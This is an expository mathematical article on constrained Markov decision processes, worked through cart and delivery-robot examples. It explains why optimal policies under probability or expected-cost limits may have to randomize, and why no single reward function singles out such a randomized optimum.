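# Probability and expected-cost constraints that require randomized policies

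## Decision processes, policies and constraints

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers use MDPs for routing, machine repair, inventories and queues, and they are the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In an ordinary MDP, the agent maximizes one quantity. Many practical goals also include a constraint. For example, a delivery robot should arrive as fast as it can, but also have at least a 98% probability of arriving. Adding such a constraint gives a constrained MDP, in which the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, may have to make some choices at random. When it does, no single reward function has exactly the same set of best policies as the constrained problem.

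### The model

Kallenberg's *Finite State and Action MDPs* surveys Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is a single number, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action.

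For example, a cart serves two buildings, West and East, on opposite sides of a road. Its state is the building it is at. Each minute it can stay or cross. The work is at East, so the cart earns a reward of 1 for each minute it stays there and 0 otherwise. It begins the day at West or East with equal probability.

A run of the process yields a stream of rewards, and there are several ways to turn the stream into one number. The commonest is the discounted return, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and below 1. (One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the run ends there.) Because chance enters, the return differs from run to run, and the quantity of interest is its average over possible runs, the expected return. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is also called its value:

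$$V^\pi(r,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

Here $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution of the starting state. Suppose $\gamma = 1/2$ and the cart crosses whenever it is at West and stays whenever it is at East. If it starts at East, it collects $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$. If it starts at West, it earns nothing in the first minute and collects 1 in total. With both starts equally likely, its expected return is 1.5.

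For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a communication link, the average reward per step is often a more natural criterion. It is the limit, as $T$ grows, of the total expected reward over the first $T$ steps divided by $T$. This limit may not exist if the agent keeps changing its behaviour, and the four definitions of the criterion that Kallenberg lists can then disagree. They agree whenever the agent follows the same rule at every step. Discounting can also be dropped ($\gamma = 1$) when every run is sure to end, as a delivery does.

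### Policies

A policy is a rule that specifies how the agent acts in every situation. The most general kind assigns a probability to each action given the whole history so far. "Cross in every third minute" is a history-dependent policy for the cart, since the cart has to keep count. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, but it may still involve chance, as in "at West, cross with probability 1/3; at East, stay". A deterministic policy involves no chance. Unless memory is mentioned, the term here means a stationary deterministic policy, which has a single fixed action for each state. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ of these, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states, so the cart has four.

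An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. The reason is short. Let $v^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy, however elaborate, can secure from state $s$. Score each action available in $s$ by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v^*(s')$$

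An agent that picks among several actions at random gets the weighted average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So the agent loses nothing by always taking a top-scoring action. Each action's score depends only on the state, so the agent can take the same action every time it visits that state. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* contain the full proof that this single policy attains $v^*$ from every starting state. A randomized policy can match the deterministic one when two actions tie for the top score, but it can never do better.

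Kallenberg reports that the result for discounted rewards also holds for the average-reward criterion and several finer criteria. With a fixed number of steps, the best policy is still deterministic, though the action it chooses in a given state may have to depend on how many steps are left.

### Adding constraints

A constrained MDP has the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but several reward functions $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$. One of them is the thing to maximize and the others carry limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes the problem as

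$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi(r_0,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(r_i,\mu)\ge\theta_i,\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

where the thresholds $\theta_i$ are given numbers and the maximum runs over all policies, including those with memory and those with chance. A cap on a cost fits the same mould after a change of sign. Suppose the road is dangerous and the cart's owner wants the expected discounted number of crossings to be at most 1/4. Then $r_1$ is $-1$ for each crossing and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_1$ is $-1/4$. For the delivery robot, let $r_1$ be 1 on first reaching the destination and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The expected total of $r_1$ is then the probability of arrival, and the threshold is 0.98. (Some other limits on probabilities do not reduce to an expected sum this easily.)

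The starting distribution $\mu$ matters more in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one, where a single policy is best from every starting state. The constraint limits an average over starting states, so a cart that usually begins at East can cross more freely when it begins at West. The optimal policy may therefore change with $\mu$, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat as part of the problem in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

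### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward objects to compare directly. Most of the theory of constrained MDPs works instead with the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the expected, discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If the cart crosses from West and stays at East, the share of "cross from West" is 1/4, which is the probability of starting at West (1/2) times $1-\gamma$. The share of "stay at East" is 3/4, and the other two shares are 0.

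The expected return is a sum over time of expected rewards. Group its terms by state-action pair instead of by time step, and it becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,V^\pi(r,\mu)=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

So value is linear in the occupancy measure, since it is the sum of each share times its reward. For the cart this sum is 3/4, which is indeed half of 1.5. The same formula holds for each of $r_0,\dots,r_n$, so in a constrained MDP the objective and the limits depend on the policy only through the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure does not show how much individual runs vary around their average.

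Not every list of shares belongs to some policy. Write $x(s)$ for the total share of state $s$, the sum of $x(s,a)$ over its actions. That time has to come from somewhere, either from moving in (out of a previous state $z$, by an action $b$) or from starting there:

$$x(s) = \gamma\sum_{z,b}P(s|z,b)\,x(z,b)\;+\;(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

Szepesvári shows that any $x$ that satisfies these equations and has no negative shares is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. In state $s$, that policy takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the total share of $s$, or takes any action if the total is zero. The occupancy measures of history-dependent policies satisfy the same equations, so every such policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure from the same start. Using the history therefore gives no advantage in a constrained MDP of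 this kind. The argument doesn't show that randomization is unnecessary, because the stationary counterpart may well be randomized.

### The polytope and its corners

The cart has four state-action pairs and two balance equations, so two of the shares determine the other two. Let $w$ be the share of crossing from West and $e$ the share of crossing from East. The equations then give $1/2-2w+e$ for staying at West and $1/2-2e+w$ for staying at East. Each share must be at least zero, which restricts the point $(w,e)$ to one side of a straight line in the plane. The points that meet all four requirements form a kite, with one of the cart's four deterministic policies at each corner.

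| At West | At East | $w$ | $e$ | Share of time staying at East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| cross | stay | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| cross | cross | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| stay | cross | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The kite is a polytope: a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. In two dimensions a polytope is a polygon. In three it might be a cube, and an MDP of realistic size has one in thousands of dimensions. A corner, or vertex, is a point that does not lie between two other points of the shape. The points along the edges and in the interior of the kite belong to randomized policies. Halfway along the bottom edge, at $w = 1/8$ and $e = 0$, sits the policy that crosses from West with probability 1/3 and stays at East. (The probability is 1/3 and not 1/2 because a cart that hesitates at West also spends more time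 there.)

A reward function corresponds to a direction on the paper. Points of equal value lie on parallel straight lines, and sliding such a line in the direction of increasing value until it is about to leave the kite finds the best policy. With a reward for staying at East, the last point the line touches is the corner at $w = 1/4$, $e = 0$. If each crossing also subtracts 1 from the reward, the total becomes $1/2 - 3e$. The lines are then parallel to the bottom edge, and every point on that edge is optimal. The set of points that attain the best value of some linear function is called a face. A face can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or, if the function is constant, the entire shape. The optimal occupancy measures for a single reward always form a face, and every face contains at least one corner. This gives a second, more geometric reason why a deterministic policy is always among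 the best.

That the corners are exactly the deterministic policies holds for finite MDPs in general, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has a compact proof. Suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy lay between two others. Neither of those could put any weight on an action that the deterministic policy never uses, since shares are not negative and could not cancel. Both would then prescribe the same action in every state the agent reaches, and all three measures would coincide. In the other direction, every corner is the unique best point for some reward. Each reward has a deterministic optimum, so the corner must belong to a deterministic policy. (Two deterministic policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches share a corner.)

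*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that the same holds for long-run averages, provided that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single recurring set of states. It also shows that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, as they do around the kite. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) covers undiscounted runs with an absorbing end state, like the delivery robot's, and proves that every corner with finite total time comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

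A constraint on an expected sum makes one more straight cut through the polytope. The owner's limit on crossings becomes $w+e\le 1/8$, which cuts the kite down to a small triangle near the origin. Only one of the original corners remains. No deterministic policy reaches the two new corners, at $w=1/8$ and at $e=1/8$, which is why randomization is needed. In higher dimensions the result is still a polytope. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the argument for processes with a fixed number of steps, and also shows that the combinations of values that safe policies can achieve form a polytope. Maximizing a linear function over a polytope is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Altman made this reformulation the basis of the standard book on constrained MDPs in 1999.

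### The reward hypothesis and three views of constrained goals

Researchers disagree about whether constraints are needed. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that they are not, in what is known as the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". Because a scalar is a single number, the hypothesis leaves no room for separate constraints. Szepesvári argued in 2020 that constrained MDPs count against it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) restates his objection that a constrained goal may have only randomized optima, whereas every scalar reward has a deterministic one.

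In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences among probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward function of the required kind exists exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Constrained objectives can violate two of these axioms, so defenders of a single reward who regard the axioms as conditions of rationality can argue that such objectives are not coherent goals.

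Many practitioners pick a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each constraint and maximize the single reward $r_0+\sum_i\lambda_i r_i$, which penalizes whatever the constraint limits. Each crossing, for example, lowers the cart's reward by a fixed amount. In support of this approach, Ding and colleagues note that if some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin, then at the right multiplier the best penalized value equals the best constrained value. Methods that adjust the multiplier during training are common, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* names one of them, PPO-Lagrangian, as the dominant method in practice. On this view, a constraint is a convenient way to state a trade-off that a weighted sum can express just as well.

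The case for deterministic policies is that they are easier to justify to the people their decisions affect. Szepesvári, who holds that randomization is mathematically necessary, concedes that in many applications it is "just too hard to sell". If a system chooses at random what each visitor to a website sees, or what a self-driving car does, someone will ask who is accountable and why the system acted as it did. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible but would not answer either question. An engineer who finds this persuasive will restrict the search to deterministic policies and accept a lower value of $r_0$.

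## Why the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize

A delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes. The safe route takes 10 minutes, and the robot always arrives. The fast route takes 4 minutes, but the robot fails to arrive on 4% of trips, which also count as 4 minutes each. The operator wants to minimize the average time while keeping the probability of arrival at least 98%.

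There are two deterministic policies, one for each route. The fast route fails too often, so the best deterministic policy is to take the safe route every time, at 10 minutes. If the robot instead takes the fast route with probability $p$, its average time is $10-6p$ minutes and it fails with probability $0.04p$. The operator tolerates a failure probability of 0.02, which caps $p$ at 1/2. A higher $p$ saves time, so the best choice is 1/2. The robot then tosses a fair coin before each trip, averages 7 minutes and fails on 2% of trips. Memory doesn't help, because each run contains only one decision.

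This is consistent with the earlier argument that a randomizing agent gets an average of its actions' scores, which cannot exceed the largest score. That argument holds for time alone, since 7 minutes is worse than 4. But the 4-minute policy breaks the limit, and a mixture containing it does not. Whether the fast route is acceptable depends on how often the robot takes it, so the robot cannot find the best policy by scoring each route separately and picking the one with the highest score.

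Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, draw the same contrast in general. With two or more costs, randomization can achieve combinations that no deterministic policy achieves. Their example, taken from Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, is a process in which only one of the agent's choices matters. Going left incurs only the first kind of cost, and going right only the second. Choosing by a fair coin flip splits the cost evenly between the two kinds, which neither deterministic policy can do. Compared with this policy, no other policy lowers one cost without raising the other.

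### The linear program

For larger problems, one can find the best policy by linear programming over occupancy measures. In the discounted case the unknowns are the shares $x(s,a)$, and the program is

$$\max_{x}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_0(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{z,b}P(s|z,b)\,x(z,b)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma)\,\theta_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,$$

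$$x(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The equations are the balance equations from before, and the $n$ inequalities are the limits. The best $x$ determines a stationary policy, as described earlier.

For the cart with its limit on crossings, the program maximizes the share of time staying at East, $1/2+w-2e$, over the small triangle of the kite that satisfies the limit. At the triangle's three corners, this share is 1/2 (never cross), 5/8 (at $w=1/8$, $e=0$) and 1/4 (at $w=0$, $e=1/8$). The policy that crosses from West with probability 1/3 and always stays at East achieves the maximum of 5/8. Its expected return is 1.25, compared with 1 for never crossing, the only deterministic policy within the limit.

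The robot's problem has no discounting, so its program needs different variables. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use the expected number of times that the agent takes each action in each state before it reaches a goal. Expected departures from a state must exceed expected entries into it by the probability of starting there. The probability of reaching a goal is then the expected number of moves into it, since a run ends on arrival. For the robot there are only two variables, $y_{\text{safe}}$ and $y_{\text{fast}}$, and the program is

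$$\min\;10\,y_{\text{safe}}+4\,y_{\text{fast}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_{\text{safe}}+y_{\text{fast}}=1,\quad y_{\text{safe}}+0.96\,y_{\text{fast}}\ge0.98,\quad y_{\text{safe}},\,y_{\text{fast}}\ge0.$$

In larger undiscounted problems these expected counts can be infinite, because a policy may keep revisiting the same states forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore delete every state from which no goal is reachable, then show that it is enough to consider policies that have some chance of reaching a goal from every remaining state. This makes the counts finite. They then prove that if every run stops at the first goal it reaches, a stationary policy can meet any list of arrival thresholds that some policy meets.

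The robot's polytope is a line segment with the safe route at one end and the fast route at the other. The arrival limit removes the half nearer the fast route, so the original midpoint becomes a new corner. As with the cart's kite, a single limit adds new corners where its boundary crosses an edge between two deterministic policies. At least one corner of the remaining set is always optimal. If an original corner is optimal, so is a deterministic policy. If the only optimum is a new corner, every optimal policy randomizes.

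The linear program is small, with one variable for each state-action pair, and solving it doesn't require listing the polytope's corners. Etessami and colleagues construct processes with $m$ states in which the trade-off curve between two arrival probabilities has $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ corners, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $m$. For one given threshold, solving the linear program still gives an optimal policy in polynomial time. *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* (Guo and Song, 2011) extends the formulation to continuous time and very general state spaces.

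*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) points out that matching every policy with a stationary one typically requires either discounting or a process that ends at a single set of targets. If an agent has two targets and can visit one after the other, the best policy may have to remember which it has already reached. Adding that memory to the state makes stationary policies sufficient again. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) places limits on subprocesses as well as on the whole process. Under such limits, the best history-dependent policy can be strictly better than every stationary one, and even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method is known. Neither complication affects the delivery robot, because its only limit is on the whole run and the run ends on arrival.

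### How much randomization is necessary

An optimal policy may have to randomize, but with $n$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most $n$ states, however many states there are. The proof consists of counting the variables in the linear program.

We turn each limit into an equation by introducing a slack variable, which is the margin by which the policy meets the limit and must be at least zero. The program now has $|S|+n$ equations, one for each state and one for each limit. In any optimal solution, we call a variable active if it is positive. If there are more active variables than equations, then by linear algebra there is a direction in which we can change only the active variables and keep every equation true.

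A small step along this direction keeps all the variables nonnegative, and so does a small step the opposite way. Neither step can improve the objective, because the solution was already optimal. Since the objective is linear, it must be constant along the whole line. The direction must change some of the shares, because the shares determine the slack variables. The shares always add up to 1, so some of them shrink as others grow, and moving further along the line eventually brings an active variable to zero. Stopping there gives a solution that is just as good and has fewer active variables. Repeating this leads to an optimal solution with at most $|S|+n$ active variables.

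Every state that the policy visits must have at least one action with a positive share. If the policy visits all $|S|$ states, these actions account for $|S|$ active variables, which leaves at most $n$ for additional actions. Each state where the policy randomizes uses at least one of the additional variables, so the policy randomizes in at most $n$ states. The same bound holds if some states are unvisited. Nothing flows into an unvisited state, so its balance equation contains no active variables. We can therefore remove the state and its equation and apply the same argument to the rest.

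The cart has two states and one limit, so the bound allows three active variables. The optimal policy uses all three: crossing from West (1/8), staying at West (1/4) and staying at East (5/8). With two limits, a policy might randomize between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in a single state.

Suppose the robot's orders come from five districts with equal probability, and each district has the same pair of routes. The robot could toss a coin in all five districts, or it could take the fast route in two, take the safe route in two others, and toss a coin only in the fifth. Either way it takes the fast route on half of all trips, so it averages 7 minutes and fails 2% of the time. The bound guarantees that a policy of the second kind exists. Without a coin, the robot's best policy is to take the fast route in two districts, which gives an average of 7.6 minutes and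 a failure rate of 1.6%. Taking it in a third district would raise the failure rate to 2.4%.

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman's 1999 book with the version of the bound for finite discounted problems, where at most $|S|+n$ state-action pairs have positive probability. Ross proved the corresponding result for long-run averages in 1989, in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, assuming that under every deterministic policy the process settles into a single recurring set of states. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), a study of when to switch off roadside transmitters, cites a result by Beutler and Ross for one limit on a long-run average. When such a limit binds, the optimal policy randomizes between two deterministic policies, unless the constraint boundary passes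 exactly through a corner.

In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz extended the discounted result to countably many states. Counting equations no longer works there because there are infinitely many, but some optimal stationary policy still uses at most $n$ more actions than a deterministic one. They also prove that an optimal policy can randomize only before some step and be deterministic and stationary from then on. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008), Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum add that the optimal occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of at most $n+1$ deterministic policies, which one can order so that each policy differs from the next in a single state.

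Only limits that bind, meaning that the optimal policy meets them exactly, count towards $n$ and can make randomization necessary. If the policy satisfies a limit with room to spare, the slack variable for that limit is nonzero, which leaves one fewer nonzero variable for additional actions. Limits that duplicate one another count only once. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a version of this for long-run averages. If the binding constraints span a space of dimension $r$, the mixture needs at most $r+1$ deterministic policies, even when the problem lists many more constraints.

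### Why the best policy depends on the start

The best policy in a constrained MDP can depend on the starting distribution, as an example from Szepesvári shows. The agent must maximize its expected reward under $r_0$ while keeping its expected reward under $r_1$ at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first action counts. There are two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 under both reward functions, or move right, which earns $+1$ under $r_0$ but $-1$ under $r_1$. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 under both.

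Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. The two values are

$$V(r_0)=\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta),\qquad V(r_1)=-\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta).$$

The first falls as $p$ rises, so the agent should stay as rarely as the limit permits. Setting the second to zero gives

$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}$$

when $\beta$ is above 1/2. When $\beta$ is 1/2 or less, the agent can always move.

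| Probability of starting left ($\beta$) | Best probability of staying ($p^*$) | Resulting value of $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each run that begins on the right adds 1 to the constrained total, and each move from the left subtracts 1, so each right-hand start offsets one move. If three quarters of runs begin on the left, the agent can move in a third of those runs. If all runs begin on the left, there are no right-hand starts to offset a move, so the agent must stay. Therefore, no stationary policy is best for every starting distribution $\beta$.

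In this example, "always stay" is optimal for each starting state when that state is certain. An agent that starts on the left has to stay, and an agent that starts on the right has no choice to make. (A note in Szepesvári's post names the policy that always moves instead, but that policy violates the limit when the agent starts on the left.) However, "always stay" is not optimal for any of the mixed starts in the table. Finding the best policy for each starting state and combining the answers therefore fails here, although it works in an ordinary MDP.

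Feinstein and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the best choices for different starting states conflict. Their example has two states, $A$ and $B$, and two actions that do not affect where the process goes next. One action incurs only the first kind of cost and the other only the second. Suppose we want a run from $A$ to incur only the first kind and a run from $B$ only the second. Either goal can be achieved alone, but runs from both starts can be in the same state at the same step. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time must choose in the same way for both runs there, so it cannot meet both goals. An agent that remembered its starting state could meet both.

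This also affects learning algorithms. Ding and colleagues note that some convergence results for games played over the states of a Markov process assume a single policy that is optimal from every state. Those results do not carry over to constrained MDPs, so they develop new techniques for their proofs.

### When a deterministic policy is enough

In the simplest case, a best deterministic policy for the problem without the limit already satisfies the limit, so it is still optimal when the limit is added. For example, a robot that needs only a 95% chance of arrival can take the fast route every time. The table below gives the best policies for other thresholds.

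| Required probability of arrival | Best probability of the fast route | Average time | Best deterministic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 96% | 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 97% | 3/4 | 5.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 98% | 1/2 | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 1/4 | 8.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100% | 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

At thresholds of 96% and 100%, the boundary passes through one of the original corners, so the optimal policy is deterministic even though the limit binds. Every threshold strictly between 96% and 100% requires the robot to randomize. A threshold set outside the model, for example by a contract or a regulation, will rarely put the boundary on a corner.

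A deterministic policy is also enough if the operator's only requirement is a minimum probability of arrival, such as 98%. The operator can check whether this is possible by maximizing the probability of arrival. Etessami and colleagues show that this single-objective problem has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so that policy meets the threshold if any policy can. The same is true of arriving within a fixed number of steps, as *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) notes, if the policy can count the steps.

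This holds only for one threshold at a time. Suppose the operator asks for a 98% chance of arrival and an average time of at most 7 minutes, with nothing to maximize. A deterministic policy can meet either requirement alone, the first by taking the safe route and the second by taking the fast one, but only the fair coin meets both. Randomization can therefore be needed even without an objective. The need arises when two requirements, or a requirement and an objective, conflict over which policy to use.

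Finally, the surroundings may supply enough chance that the policy doesn't need to randomize. Suppose the robot's state includes the exact air temperature, which varies continuously and has no effect on either route. The rule "take the fast route if the temperature is below its median" is deterministic, since it fixes one action for every state. Yet the robot takes each route on half of its trips, averaging 7 minutes with 2% failures. With the five districts, the best average was 7.6 minutes because no set of whole districts makes up exactly half of the orders. A temperature threshold can divide the states in any proportion because temperature is continuous.

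Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, prove that for a class of processes, deterministic stationary policies achieve every combination of expected totals that any policy can achieve, for any finite number of rewards and costs. The result applies to processes that end in finite expected time (with a technical condition that makes this uniform over policies) and are atomless, which means that no single state has positive probability at the start or after any move. They also show that without the atomless condition, randomizing among $d+1$ deterministic policies is enough for $d$ expected totals. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had proved the atomless result earlier for a somewhat narrower class of state spaces.

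The theorem does not help the original robot, which starts every trip from the same state and so has nothing to condition its choice on. An engineer could add a sensor reading to the robot's state, if the reading is continuous and its distribution is known. The policy would then be formally deterministic, but the route of each customer's parcel would still depend on chance.

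## Why no single reward picks out a randomized optimum

With a 98% arrival limit, the delivery robot's best policy is to toss a fair coin before each trip. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward function, so an engineer who wants to train the robot to do this has to find a suitable reward. Whether one exists depends on what the engineer requires of it.

### Four ways to express a goal

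The weakest requirement on a reward is that it make the intended policy optimal. A reward of 0 for every state and action meets this requirement for any policy, because it makes all policies equally good. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) rules out this solution by requiring a positive gap in value between the policies the designer wants and those the designer doesn't.

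A more useful requirement is that the intended policy be the only optimal one, so an agent that maximizes the reward has to follow it.

Some goals can be met by more than one policy. For example, a robot meets the goal "arrive with probability at least 98%" if it takes the fast route on at most half of its trips. For such a goal, we can look for a reward whose optimal policies are exactly the ones that meet the goal.

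The most demanding requirement is that the reward rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, adopt it because training in a complex environment rarely finds the true optimum. If training stops at an imperfect policy, a reward that correctly identifies only the optimum doesn't guarantee that this policy is a good one. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for comparing 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings they can produce.

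For the robot's 98% goal, a single reward can meet only the weakest of these requirements.

### The face argument

Let $x^*$ be the occupancy measure of a policy that randomizes in some state it visits. The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which use one action per state, so $x^*$ is not a corner.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this for occupancy measures: the set of them is what one gets by mixing the finitely many points that belong to deterministic policies. We can therefore write

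$$x^*=\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2+\dots+\alpha_kx_k,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ belong to deterministic policies, there are at least two of them, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1.

Now choose any reward. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so the values satisfy the same equation:

$$V^*=\alpha_1V_1+\alpha_2V_2+\dots+\alpha_kV_k.$$

Suppose the randomized policy is optimal for this reward. Then no $V_i$ is larger than $V^*$. Their weighted average is $V^*$, so none can be smaller either, because that would bring the average below $V^*$. Every $V_i$ therefore equals $V^*$, and all the deterministic policies in the mix are also optimal. So a randomized policy is never the only optimal policy for a reward.

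Every point between two optima is also optimal. Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that a randomized optimum always comes with at least a line segment of other optima. These optima make up the face of the polytope described earlier, and *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) starts from this face to study rewards that change over time. A face that contains a point between two others must contain both of them, and only corners are single-point faces.

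According to Skalse and Abate, a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when it contains every policy that keeps to some list of permitted actions for each state, and no others. Such a list can permit two actions in the same state, but it can't set their probabilities. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, no reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) similarly states that the optimal policies are exactly the optimal deterministic policies and their mixtures.

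For a constrained MDP, the extra optima include at least one policy that breaks a limit. Suppose that every best policy of the constrained problem randomizes, and let $x^*$ belong to one of them. If all the deterministic policies in its mix satisfied the limits, none could do better than $x^*$ on the objective $r_0$. Their weighted average equals the value of $x^*$, so each would have to match it. A deterministic policy would then be best, which contradicts the assumption, so at least one policy in the mix must break a limit. Any reward that makes the constrained optimum optimal also makes that policy optimal, and an algorithm that maximizes the reward perfectly may return it.

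### The delivery robot

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per minute and earns a bonus of $B$ points on arrival. The safe route is then worth $B-10$ points on average, and the fast route is worth $0.96B-4$.

| Bonus for arrival | Safe route every time | Fast route every time | Fair coin | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92 | 91 | fast route only |
| 150 | 140 | 140 | 140 | all |
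| 200 | 190 | 188 | 189 | safe route only |

Choosing the route by a fair coin flip is optimal only if the bonus is exactly 150. At that bonus, every other policy is optimal too, including always taking the fast route, which fails on 4% of trips. The same problem arises with any other reward. If the safe route has average reward $u$ and the fast route has average reward $v$, the coin flip has average reward $(u+v)/2$, which equals the larger of the two only when $u=v$.

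With five districts, one of the robot's best policies tosses a coin in a single district. Any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes both of the deterministic policies it mixes optimal. One of those takes the fast route in three districts and fails too often. Similarly, the cart's best policy crosses from West with probability 1/3, and any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to cross from West every time, which produces twice as many crossings as the owner allows.

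Calling a policy the "only optimum" for a reward means that no other occupancy measure is optimal. Policies that differ only in states the agent never visits share an occupancy measure, so they have the same expected return under every reward. Abel and colleagues give a small example of this limitation, in which a designer wants a particular action in a state that the agent cannot reach. Subramani and colleagues show that the same limitation applies to any objective built from the expected returns of several rewards. A policy that randomizes only in states it never visits therefore counts as deterministic for the argument above.

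### The set of acceptable policies

The engineer might accept any policy that arrives with probability at least 98%, not only the coin flip. Let $p$ be the probability of taking the fast route. The acceptable policies are those with $p$ between 0 and 1/2. The policy with $p=1/4$ is acceptable and randomizes, so any reward that makes it optimal also makes the unacceptable policy $p=1$ optimal. The robot's polytope is a line segment whose only faces are its two ends and the whole segment. The acceptable set is half of the segment, so it is not a face.

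The same happens with any limit on an expected total, provided that some policy breaks the limit and another satisfies it with room to spare. On the straight line in the polytope from the first policy to the second, points close enough to the second also satisfy the limit, so the reward has to make them optimal. Value changes at a constant rate along the line, so if it changed at all, one end would be better than these points. Value must therefore be constant along the line, which makes the policy that breaks the limit optimal as well.

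A reward can therefore express the set exactly in only two cases. If every policy satisfies the limit, as with an arrival threshold of 96% or less, a reward of 0 everywhere works. If the threshold is the highest value any policy can reach, which is 100% for the robot, a reward of 1 for arrival works. No reward works for thresholds strictly between 96% and 100%.

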